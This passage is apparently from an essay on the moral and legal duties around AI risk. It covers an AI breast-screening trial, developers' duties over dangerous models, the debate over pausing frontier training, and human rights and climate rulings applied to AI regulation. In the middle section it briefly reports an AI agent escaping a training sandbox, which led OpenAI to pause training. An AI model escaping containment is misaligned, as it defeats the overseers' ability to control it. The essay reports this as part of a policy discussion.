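Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a much easier case. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, with no more false alarms, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it. That is about 67 more cancers found at screening for every thousand women with breast cancer.

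The trial doesn't show how many lives this would save. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Finding a cancer earlier also doesn't always help, since some cancers would never have made the patient ill. Still, researchers have measured the benefit in a large trial, whereas Bostrom's 1,400 years are an assumption about medicine that doesn't exist. The risks also fall mainly on the women who stand to benefit, rather than on all eight billion people alive. Those women can decline screening, and a hospital can stop using the tool if it performs badly.

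A public health service that already offers screening has a positive duty to protect these women from disease, and it probably breaches that duty if it could easily adopt the tool and doesn't. A health service with only one working scanner might do more good by buying a second one than by adopting the tool. But cost is a weak excuse if the software also saves staff time, and the trial's interim results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

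A health service could reasonably wait until the results came out. Now that they are out, it can still reasonably spend a few months checking that the tool works with its own scanners and patients, because a system that performs well in Sweden might miss more cancers elsewhere. This check is a precautionary duty, since a tool that misses tumours could harm women who would have had a correct diagnosis without it. Once the local results are good, the service has less reason to wait. If it kept asking for more evidence without saying what would be enough, it would be failing the women whose cancers it missed.

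A regulator that prevents a willing hospital from using the tool needs a better reason than a hospital that can't afford it, because the regulator blocks help that someone else is willing to give. It could ban the tool if it found that the software missed tumours in women with dense breast tissue, for example, though requiring a radiologist to check those scans would usually be enough. The dangers of superintelligence wouldn't justify a ban unless selling this tool made them worse. The developer has the weakest duty to supply the tool. A company doesn't normally wrong patients by declining to sell something new, but if hospitals have replaced their second radiologist with its software, switching it off without warning would leave women less protected than they were before the hospitals adopted it.

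## What do the companies that build risky AI owe?

A company that has released a dangerous AI model has more reason to deal with the danger than a bystander who notices it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, writing mainly about world poverty, used the term "intermediate duties" for duties to avert harm that one's own past conduct would otherwise cause. They are weaker than the duty not to do harm but stronger than a bystander's duty to help.

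### A danger already in motion

Suppose a company publishes a chemistry model for anyone to download. Its testers were careful and found nothing wrong, but six months later the company learns that a simple trick makes the model output instructions for producing a nerve agent. Thousands of people have copies by then, so the company can't switch the model off. It could still spend $50 million on warning governments, persuading websites to remove the model and stockpiling antidotes. A charity with $50 million might reasonably buy bed nets instead if they would save more lives, but the company isn't free to do that, because the people its model endangers have a claim on it that they don't have on the charity.

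A company that builds risky AI must act first to prevent harm from it, even if the company was careful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who thinks a developer should answer for harm caused by its own carelessness. That is a familiar standard for deciding who must pay compensation afterwards, but it is too narrow while someone can still prevent the harm. A camper who takes every precaution with a fire must still be the first to fetch water when the wind carries a spark into the forest.

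The case is simpler if the company runs the model on its own servers. Every further answer then comes from a system the company chooses to keep running, so the ordinary duty not to do harm requires it to fix the model or switch it off. In a related case in September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may be true, but it doesn't make the pause a gift to the public, just as the camper's effort isn't a gift to the forest's owner.

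Doing nothing about the downloaded copies is harder to classify. Philosophers call it letting oneself do harm, and Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have used such cases to challenge the doctrine of doing and allowing. Suppose the nerve agent will kill fifty people unless the company shuts down a data centre that also controls a hospital's ventilators, and the shutdown would kill ten patients. If standing by counts as killing the fifty, the company must kill either fifty people or ten, and it seems it should kill the ten. But a company may not kill ten patients to repair its own mistake. If standing by only allows the fifty deaths, the company owes those people no more than a stranger does, which also seems wrong.

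Unruh considers whether such cases are doing harm, allowing harm, or a separate category she calls "dallowing". In *Letting Climate Change* (2021), she concludes that they are unusual cases of allowing harm, in which the agent has an additional reason to step in. On this view, the company owes much more help than a stranger would, but it still must not kill the patients. This fits Pogge's ranking, though neither Unruh nor Pogge gives a way to measure how much stronger the company's duty is.

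Intermediate duties can also protect people not yet born. If copies of the model survive until 2070, they could help kill someone conceived in 2040, and the company may have gone bankrupt long before then. The company therefore has to act while it can, perhaps by paying into a fund that will outlast it.

### Can good works make up for a risk?

A company that can't remove a risk might try to make up for it elsewhere, as an airline passenger does when she pays for trees to absorb the carbon from her flight. Suppose a new model adds two in a million to each living person's risk of dying in an AI-assisted attack, which comes to 16,000 expected deaths. If the company spends some of its profits on malaria medicine that will save 20,000 children, then on a simple count there will be 4,000 fewer expected deaths overall.

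Unruh argues that the relation between the agent and the particular victim is what matters in offsetting. A woman in Oslo who will never be near malaria bears the risk but doesn't benefit from the medicine. Telling her that a child in Malawi will live doesn't answer her complaint, which is about what the company is doing to her.

The company has a much better answer if it funds safety research that its rivals adopt and that lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI-assisted attack by three in a million. The woman in Oslo is then safer from that kind of attack than she would be if the company had never existed. But the company can count only research it didn't already owe, which excludes tests on its own model because those are part of its precautionary duty. The research also has to work. If it has only an even chance of success, the expected reduction is 1.5 in a million, and the woman is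 worse off on balance.

As an offset, a cure for cancer would fall between the malaria medicine and the safety research. It would benefit the woman in Oslo, but it wouldn't cancel the risk to her because it would protect her from a different kind of death. An offset also has to last as long as the danger. Research that protects people until 2040 doesn't help someone whom a copied model endangers in 2070.

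### The developers' case

Amodei's defence of Anthropic is partly a claim that the company more than offsets the risk it creates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they are willing to hold them back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

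Amodei thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He adds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

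Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies need a lead over their rivals to take costly safety measures, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The blogger Scott Alexander would prefer a pause, but takes a similar view of what to do if attempts to agree on one fail. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies most concerned about safety second.

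A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the argument illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI, and 60% if somebody else does. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the careful company would save 1.6 billion people in expectation by building it instead. Anyone who thinks the company should stop has to explain why it should leave people facing the greater danger.

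### Would someone less careful build it?

The argument needs four premises:

1. If the company stopped, somebody else would build a similar system about as soon.
2. The other system would be more dangerous.
3. The company's participation would prevent the more dangerous system or make it safer, without adding a greater danger of its own.
4. If all this is true, the company may impose the risk.

There is some evidence that leading companies are replaceable. Amodei says that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. But followers may depend on leaders. The commenter who supplied the percentages suggests that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because American companies made it harder to train new models on the outputs of their own. If that is right, a leader that stopped would also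 slow some of its rivals.

Good evidence that the rival would be more dangerous is harder to find. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan works out much the same as openly domineering ones, because both rest on the thought that "we are the good guys". Any company can think this about itself, including the least careful one, which must be wrong. Outside evaluators who had seen the safety work at several companies could make a fairer comparison. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

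The premise about participation is the most doubtful. The calculation above assumes that the careful company replaces its rival. If the rival builds its own system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance that both turn out well is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, compared with 60% if the careful company had stayed out. The careful company's example would have to cut the rival's risk from 40% to 25% to bring the chance back to 60%. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei partly agrees. He says the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

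Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing may reject the argument even if the company is right about the facts. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons but could take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it more enthusiastically. Williams thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for the actions of others. On the figures above, a company that builds the system kills 1.6 billion people in expectation, while one that leaves it to the rival allows 3.2 billion deaths. Foot's rescuers may not kill one person to save five, so it is hard to see why a company may kill one for every two it saves.

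But the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas the company would cut the same people's risk of the same kind of death from 40% to 20%. By Unruh's test of ex ante risk, this greatly weakens the reason against building the system. If a company could establish the three factual premises, its argument would probably succeed. But the evidence for them is poor, and a company that stands to earn billions of dollars if they are true is badly placed to judge that evidence.

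### Stopping alone

Even a sound version of the argument gives a company no reason to carry on if its rivals would stop too. Alexander coined the term SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whether or not anyone else does. He thinks stopping would hurt humanity's chances if the race went on without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls to stop will help on balance even then.

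Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course between the two positions, in which a leading company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody followed. This would help show whether rivals really would carry on. Suppose a three-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% if the other companies joined, and raise it to 21% if they didn't. The pause is then worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-sixteen chance that they will join. Irving acknowledges that, in practice, companies don't usually act on the kind of ambiguous evidence they would have about each other's intentions.

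In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that companies should stop without any such conditions. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down a little when he needs to stop the car. This is an intermediate duty in its strongest form, and it would be hard to dispute if only one company were building risky AI. When there are several, a company must also consider whether a competitor will cause the disaster anyway. Even so, a company that isn't sure what the others will do has a strong reason to slow down or stop.

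### People who have no say

Almost everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe has no part in the decisions to build risky AI. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between those who make decisions about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. In one of their examples, a passenger in a self-driving taxi faces some risk but gets a ride, and could have taken the bus. A pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi may get nothing from it and has no control over how it drives.

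Douglas and colleagues argue that people in the pedestrian's position depend on those who make the decisions and risk being dominated by them. They take the idea of domination from republican political theory, which is concerned with people at the mercy of someone else's choices, as a slave is even when the master is kind. Similarly, a developer that never harmed anyone might still wrong people if it alone decided how much danger they had to live with. Häggström fears that Amodei may do something like this by setting off runaway AI progress "without asking the rest of us for proper informed consent".

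Douglas and colleagues argue that decision makers are responsible for the risks they impose, and that meeting their responsibilities to the people affected keeps dependence from turning into domination. Those responsibilities include being able to explain their decisions. Explanations may not be enough if the company can ignore any reply. Evaluators inside the company help more if they can publish what they find, and a government that can block a dangerous model helps more still. People born in 2060 can't ask for an explanation now, so somebody has to ask on their behalf, and a company's own safety staff are a poor choice if it can dismiss them for asking.

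### The promises of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for greater caution on 30 November 2026. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

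Anthropic's delay is a way of meeting a precautionary duty to everyone whom a stolen or badly trained model might harm, including people not yet born. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research will continue during the delay.

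A delay of two or three days is almost useless to a government that needs time to prepare, but it could still be a worthwhile precaution. If six weeks of work halved the chance that someone would steal the model, people would be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. The delay would also do little harm to patients. If it postponed medical advances by three days, and those advances would have prevented every death in that time, about 510,000 people would die. If all deaths count alike, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 16,000 would make up for those deaths.

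Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay will achieve this. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Amodei stresses that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice in such a close race, although Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. How much Anthropic sacrifices matters less than how much risk the delay removes.

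Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require every company to wait 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table compares its results with Lifland's, which assume that the waits continue for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

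| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
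| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume, slowly, only if the negotiations failed. If he is right about the time needed, a 14-day wait meets only a small part of what Anthropic owes.

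Amodei's proposed laws would bind every developer. By supporting them, Anthropic helps protect people from other companies' models, which is a positive duty. That support doesn't excuse any danger from its own models. The laws would also take away the excuse that less careful rivals will carry on regardless.

OpenAI's plan is mostly a proposal to other companies. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative", but also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, and companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI says the rules should be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. As Constantin reports, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen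 if a company didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is too dismissive, because an agreement among rivals has to start with a proposal. If the agreement succeeded, it would help to protect people from all the companies that signed. But a proposal doesn't make OpenAI's own models safer, and the September pause did more to meet the company's duty not to harm. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If it means this, it has a reason to hold back whether or not its rivals agree. OpenAI suggests basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. It could apply that limit to itself now by refusing to train any model that its staff don't expect to be able to monitor.

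## What do human rights and constitutional law require of states?

A state has duties under its constitution and the human rights treaties it has joined, and it can't drop them as easily as a company can abandon a safety promise that becomes expensive to keep. Lawyers commonly divide them into duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. To respect the right to life, a state must not kill people unlawfully, so its army may not let an unreliable AI system choose targets. To protect that right, the state must stop others from killing people, for example by regulating companies whose models could help someone make a poison. To fulfil it, the state must provide some of what people need to live, such as hospitals.

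The duty to respect rights is mainly negative, while the duties to protect and fulfil them are positive. These three duties closely resemble Shue's, but fulfilling a right can include improving the lives of people who have not lost anything. States' obligations concerning companies fall mainly under the duty to protect. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states must protect people from abuses by companies, while companies have a responsibility to respect rights, though this is not in itself a legal duty. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) how these principles apply to organisations that buy and use AI.

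Courts usually enforce negative duties more strictly than positive ones. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the usual reason in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). A right against interference prohibits particular conduct, whereas a duty of protection leaves open how the state should meet it, so the legislature has to choose. Judges can tell the police to stop beating a prisoner, but they are badly placed to choose among ten plans for preventing floods. This reasoning is about which branch of government should decide. It resembles the doctrine of doing and allowing, but it would make sense even if allowing deaths were exactly as bad as causing them.

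### What a state knew or should have known

The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has concluded that states must therefore sometimes act to protect people from others. In the Osman case of 1998, a teacher in London had become obsessed with a pupil, then shot him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The judges asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and whether they then failed to do what anyone could reasonably expect of them. The family lost on this point because the judges did not think the police should have recognised such a risk.

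The test is easier to meet when the danger comes from a hazardous activity. In 1991, experts warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip on the edge of Istanbul. It exploded two years later, and the landslide that followed killed 39 people in the houses below. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. It was enough that the authorities knew, or should have known, that people near the tip were in danger, even though no official could have known which families would die.

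Scientific uncertainty doesn't always excuse a state either. In January 2025, the same court ruled against Italy over an area near Naples where criminals had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The judges held that Italy had a duty to protect the residents even though nobody could be certain how the pollution had affected each person's health. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main global treaty on civil and political rights, goes further. In its guidance, it says that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat even if nobody dies.

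Suppose a government laboratory finds that a chemistry model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and the ministry files the report and does nothing. If someone then uses the model to kill forty people, the ministry is in much the same position as the Turkish authorities. If no reasonable test would have found the flaw, the ministry's position is closer to that of the London police. But a ministry can't escape responsibility by refusing to test, because judges will also ask what it should have known.

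### Three climate rulings

In all these cases, the people in danger were already alive. Judges have had to think harder about future generations in climate cases, and three of those matter most here. The first is the German order of 2021, often called Neubauer after one of the young people who brought the case. The second is the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). The third is the International Court of Justice's July opinion on the *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), which the UN General Assembly requested.

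| Court | What the state must do | To whom it owes this | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Constitutional Court | Protect life from climate change, and avoid leaving most of the burden of cutting emissions until later | Living people, who can sue; also future generations, for whom nobody can sue | Binding in Germany |
| European Court of Human Rights | Adopt and apply rules capable of limiting climate change | Living people within the state's jurisdiction | Binding on Switzerland; a precedent for other members |
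| International Court of Justice | Take great care to prevent significant harm to the climate, with due regard for future generations | All other states | Advisory, though it interprets law that does bind states |

The German complainants objected to a 2019 law that required the country to cut its emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but left the later cuts mostly unplanned. The court rejected their main argument, that the state was failing to protect their lives and property. German judges find a breach of a duty of protection only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of the goal. Germany had set targets, and it could also protect people in other ways, such as making room for rivers to flood safely.

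The judges rejected the complaint that the state was protecting people too little, but some of the complainants won on a similar complaint, that the Federal Climate Change Act threatened their freedom. The German constitution requires the state to stop climate change from continuing indefinitely, so the country can emit only a limited amount in total. The more the law let people emit before 2030, the more harshly the state would have to restrict travel, heating and farming afterwards. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) calls this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom in its summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*. The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to plan the later cuts properly.

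The complainants relied on their own rights. The judges held that people not yet born currently have no fundamental rights, although the state's duty to protect life can extend to them. A girl who was ten in 2021 could therefore complain about restrictions she would face in 2040, but nobody could bring the same complaint for a child who will be born in 2040.

A teenager might make a similar argument about AI. Suppose a government lets companies publish ever more capable models, and later has to inspect everybody's computers to stop people from running a dangerous one. She could say that the permissive law is using up her future freedom. Her case would be harder to win, because AI has no carbon budget and the constitution's environmental clause wouldn't obviously apply. But copies of a published model are like emitted carbon dioxide in that nobody can reliably get them back. The argument therefore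 fits models that anyone can download better than models that stay on a company's own servers.

The German judges also rejected the excuse that other countries would keep polluting. They held that a state must cut its own emissions, work for an international solution, and avoid giving other states reasons to undermine that solution. Governments often similarly say that regulating AI is pointless while their rivals carry on. This excuse is somewhat better for AI, because a country that slows down might let a less careful one take the lead, but it would not justify a government's failure to try to negotiate.

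In the Strasbourg case, an association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that heatwaves endangered them. The judges decided that the four had not shown they were affected severely enough to sue as individuals, but allowed the association to act for its members. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life by failing to set limits on its emissions and to act in time. They gave states little freedom over whether to limit emissions and much more over how to do it. The judgment is final, and the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* explains that the Council's Committee of Ministers supervises how Switzerland responds.

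The Convention's duties extend only to people who are now alive, so Switzerland owed future generations nothing under it. But the judges noted that future generations will probably suffer more from today's failures and have no part in today's decisions, so politicians may be tempted to put short-term interests first. The judges took this as a further reason for courts to review climate policy, and it affected how closely they were willing to examine the government. The same reasoning fits AI, since people who are not yet born cannot vote on what companies may build now.

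Judges should find it easier to trace harm to its source with AI than with climate change. The European Court of Human Rights observed that greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities, and no single source causes the harm. Only a few companies train frontier models, and governments know who they are, so a dangerous training run is more like the tip in Istanbul. Borders are a greater obstacle. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court also dismissed a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 33 states, partly because they were outside the jurisdiction of every state except Portugal. A teenager in Lisbon would face the same problem if she sued France over a model trained in Paris. She couldn't use the Convention against the United States, which is not a party to it.

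The International Court of Justice addressed relations between states. The General Assembly's questions mentioned "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations", as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports, but the court's answers did not give future people rights. Lalonde (2026) explains in *Implications of the ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change* that the judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, and told states to pay "due regard" to the interests of future generations. Lalonde, who once sued the Canadian government over climate change, thinks this asks too little. The requirement still has some legal weight. The judges also held that a state can break international law by failing to regulate private companies, and a government that never considered a policy's long-term effects would struggle to show that it had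 taken enough care.

The International Court of Justice said that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action. In a separate opinion, Judge Hilary Charlesworth criticized her colleagues for not explaining how the precautionary principle applies to climate change. She distinguished prevention, which deals with risks, from precaution, which deals with uncertainty. A ministry that knows one AI model in a hundred will fail dangerously has a problem of prevention. The Court's opinion gives much less guidance on precaution, which is the ministry's problem if it has no idea how often such models fail.

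### Can someone who does not exist have a right?

Two international documents deal with future generations more directly. A group of legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in 2023. They state, as quoted by Lalonde, that human rights extend to "all members of the human family, including both present and future". The UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The declaration mostly refers to future people's needs and interests.

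The experts make stronger demands on technology. They say that states violate their duty to protect future people if they fail to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to those people's rights. They give genetic engineering and geoengineering as examples. They also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead when there are reasonable grounds for concern. An AI developer would then have to show that its model was safe before a government let it proceed. In the Declaration, states promise to harness the benefits of new technologies, reduce the risks through better governance, and narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. These promises combine a duty to protect with a duty to improve, and leave governments to decide what to do when the two conflict.

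Neither document is legally binding. The experts say their principles state what human rights law already requires, but they cannot make law, and the German and Strasbourg judges read their own constitution and treaty more narrowly. The Declaration has more political weight because governments adopted it. If a government licensed a model that posed a serious risk to people in 2100, the experts would say it had violated those people's rights, while under the Declaration it would have broken a political promise.

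The economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that future generations can't have rights because people who don't exist can't have anything.

Legal positivists can reply without appealing to the rights that future people will have once they exist. They hold that what the law is depends on what legislatures, courts and states have done, not on whether it is good or philosophically tidy. The law already gives rights to companies, which have no bodies or feelings, and lets people set up trusts for grandchildren who have not been conceived. A legislature could likewise give rights to people who will be born in 2100 and appoint someone to defend them. Japan's 1946 constitution confers fundamental rights on "the people of this and future generations". In 1993, the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of themselves and unborn generations.

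This reply answers Beckerman on legal rights, but it also weakens the Maastricht Principles. If rights depend on what lawmakers have done, future people have them only where lawmakers have granted them, and in most places they haven't. When Germany reformed its constitution in 1994, the legislature made environmental protection a duty of the state but declined to give even living people an individual right to it.

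A duty of that kind avoids the non-identity problem, because a state that owes a duty to no one in particular can breach it without making any particular person worse off. Impersonal views work in a similar way. The disadvantage is that somebody must still be able to bring a case. The German judges could review the state's environmental duty only because living people had complained about their own freedom, and they turned away two environmental associations that wanted to sue as "advocates of nature".

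### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. Experts disagree about how large the risk is, and even about whether there is one, but they generally accept that it is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so this uncertainty can't justify doing nothing about a threat that could be irreversible.
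3. The right to life already requires states to protect people from threats to their lives. Read together with the precautionary principle, it requires them to regulate AI.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the argument doesn't depend on future people having rights. It also fits quite well with the test of what a state knew or should have known. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". That statement would make it hard for Britain to argue afterwards that it was unaware of the risk.

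A warning doesn't prove that the risk is real, though. The engineers in Istanbul understood how methane explodes, and the climate judges could rely on decades of reports by a UN scientific panel. Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. A technology lobby group, the Chamber of Progress, complained that a proposed Californian safety law would make developers "engage in speculative fiction". Judges would probably take the danger more seriously than that, but they may hesitate to order costly measures while experts disagree this much. That could change if the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which issued a preliminary report in 2026, gains the same authority as the climate panel.

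The claim about the precautionary principle is the most doubtful part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. In 1998, judges at the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether it was part of general international law. In 2011, a chamber of the UN's maritime tribunal said only that there was a trend toward including it. The United States has long treated precaution as an approach that governments may choose, not a binding principle, which matters because most of the leading AI companies are American. In Europe, the argument may not need the principle. If Italy had to protect people from pollution whose effects on them were uncertain, a European state may have to protect people from dangerous AI on the same basis.

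The required regulation might also be quite modest. A state would probably fail the German judges' test if it ignored the risk of extinction completely. But it would probably pass if it had independent experts test frontier models, required companies to report accidents and could stop a dangerous training run, even if many safety researchers thought only a long pause would be enough. The argument therefore supports a minimum level of regulation, but it doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence. In 2025, Druzin and colleagues could say that no existing framework dealt with extinction, but California has since adopted a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, which weakens their complaint.

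### A right to the benefits of science

Someone with a fatal illness could appeal to a different right, the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 gives everyone. Hubert (2026), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, describes three parts of this "right to science": participation in science and its applications, access to their benefits, and protection from their harmful effects. The right therefore includes a positive duty to spread benefits, which is close to a legal duty to improve people's lives.

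The right to science gives patients a stronger claim to technology that exists than to technology that might be developed. If an AI tool already helps radiologists find breast cancer, a health service that offers it only in rich cities needs to justify that choice. The covenant lets states realise its rights gradually, within the resources they have, so a poor country may need years to provide the tool everywhere. It is much harder to derive a right to have companies build superintelligence quickly. A patient who demanded that would also be asking the state to neglect other people's right to protection from the technology's harmful effects, which is part of the same right to science.

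Hubert focuses mainly on the right to participate. Commenting on Canada's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, she points out that people have had the most say over AI by opposing data centres, and that some communities have blocked or delayed projects worth billions. But by the time a company wants to build in a town, others have already decided what the technology is for and who will bear the risks. She argues that states must inform and consult the public before companies deploy important technologies widely, and that states may have begun to infringe the right to participate well before the disputes over data centres.

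This would demand a lot of governments that announce an AI strategy before consulting the public. It wouldn't necessarily slow AI down, since a well-informed public might want the benefits sooner. The UN committee that oversees the covenant takes a similar approach to risk. In its 2020 guidance, the committee supports precaution but warns that it should not hold back beneficial science. In controversial cases, it recommends open public debate about whether the risks are acceptable. Someone would need to represent future generations in that debate.

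Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified the global treaty that protects the right to life but not the one that contains the right to science, and China has done the reverse. Based on these two treaties alone, the argument for regulating AI to protect life is stronger against the United States, and the argument for sharing AI's benefits is stronger against China.

### New demands in autumn 2026

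On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI. Velez (2026) reports in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* that Bangladesh and other Global South countries led the work and wanted to prevent a few actors from controlling the technology. In *Towards a global AI human rights law*, written for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Yuval Shany writes that under the resolution, states should consider human rights when they write AI rules and take appropriate measures against harmful effects. The Council also supports human oversight, remedies for people whom AI harms, and technology transfer to developing countries.

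La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) reports that the Council wants to rule out any use of AI that doesn't respect human rights. The Council's resolution doesn't bind states, but it is useful evidence of what they are willing to accept. The UN's human rights office must report back within a year.

The Council asked for both protection and shared benefits in the same text, and the two can conflict. For example, it asked for access to open models, which would let a hospital in Dhaka adapt a medical system without paying an American company. But if the model can also help someone make a nerve agent, publishing it endangers people everywhere, including the hospital's patients. A state could reconcile the two demands by supporting open models that have passed safety tests and giving poorer countries supervised access to the more dangerous ones.

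In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society organisations praised the resolution for recognising that AI affects economic and social rights and that the wealth it creates is highly concentrated. They regretted that it did too little about surveillance and freedom of assembly. This gap is serious because surveillance is a harm that states themselves commit, so it falls under their duty to respect rights. Governments may find it easier to agree on what companies should stop doing than on limits to their own conduct.

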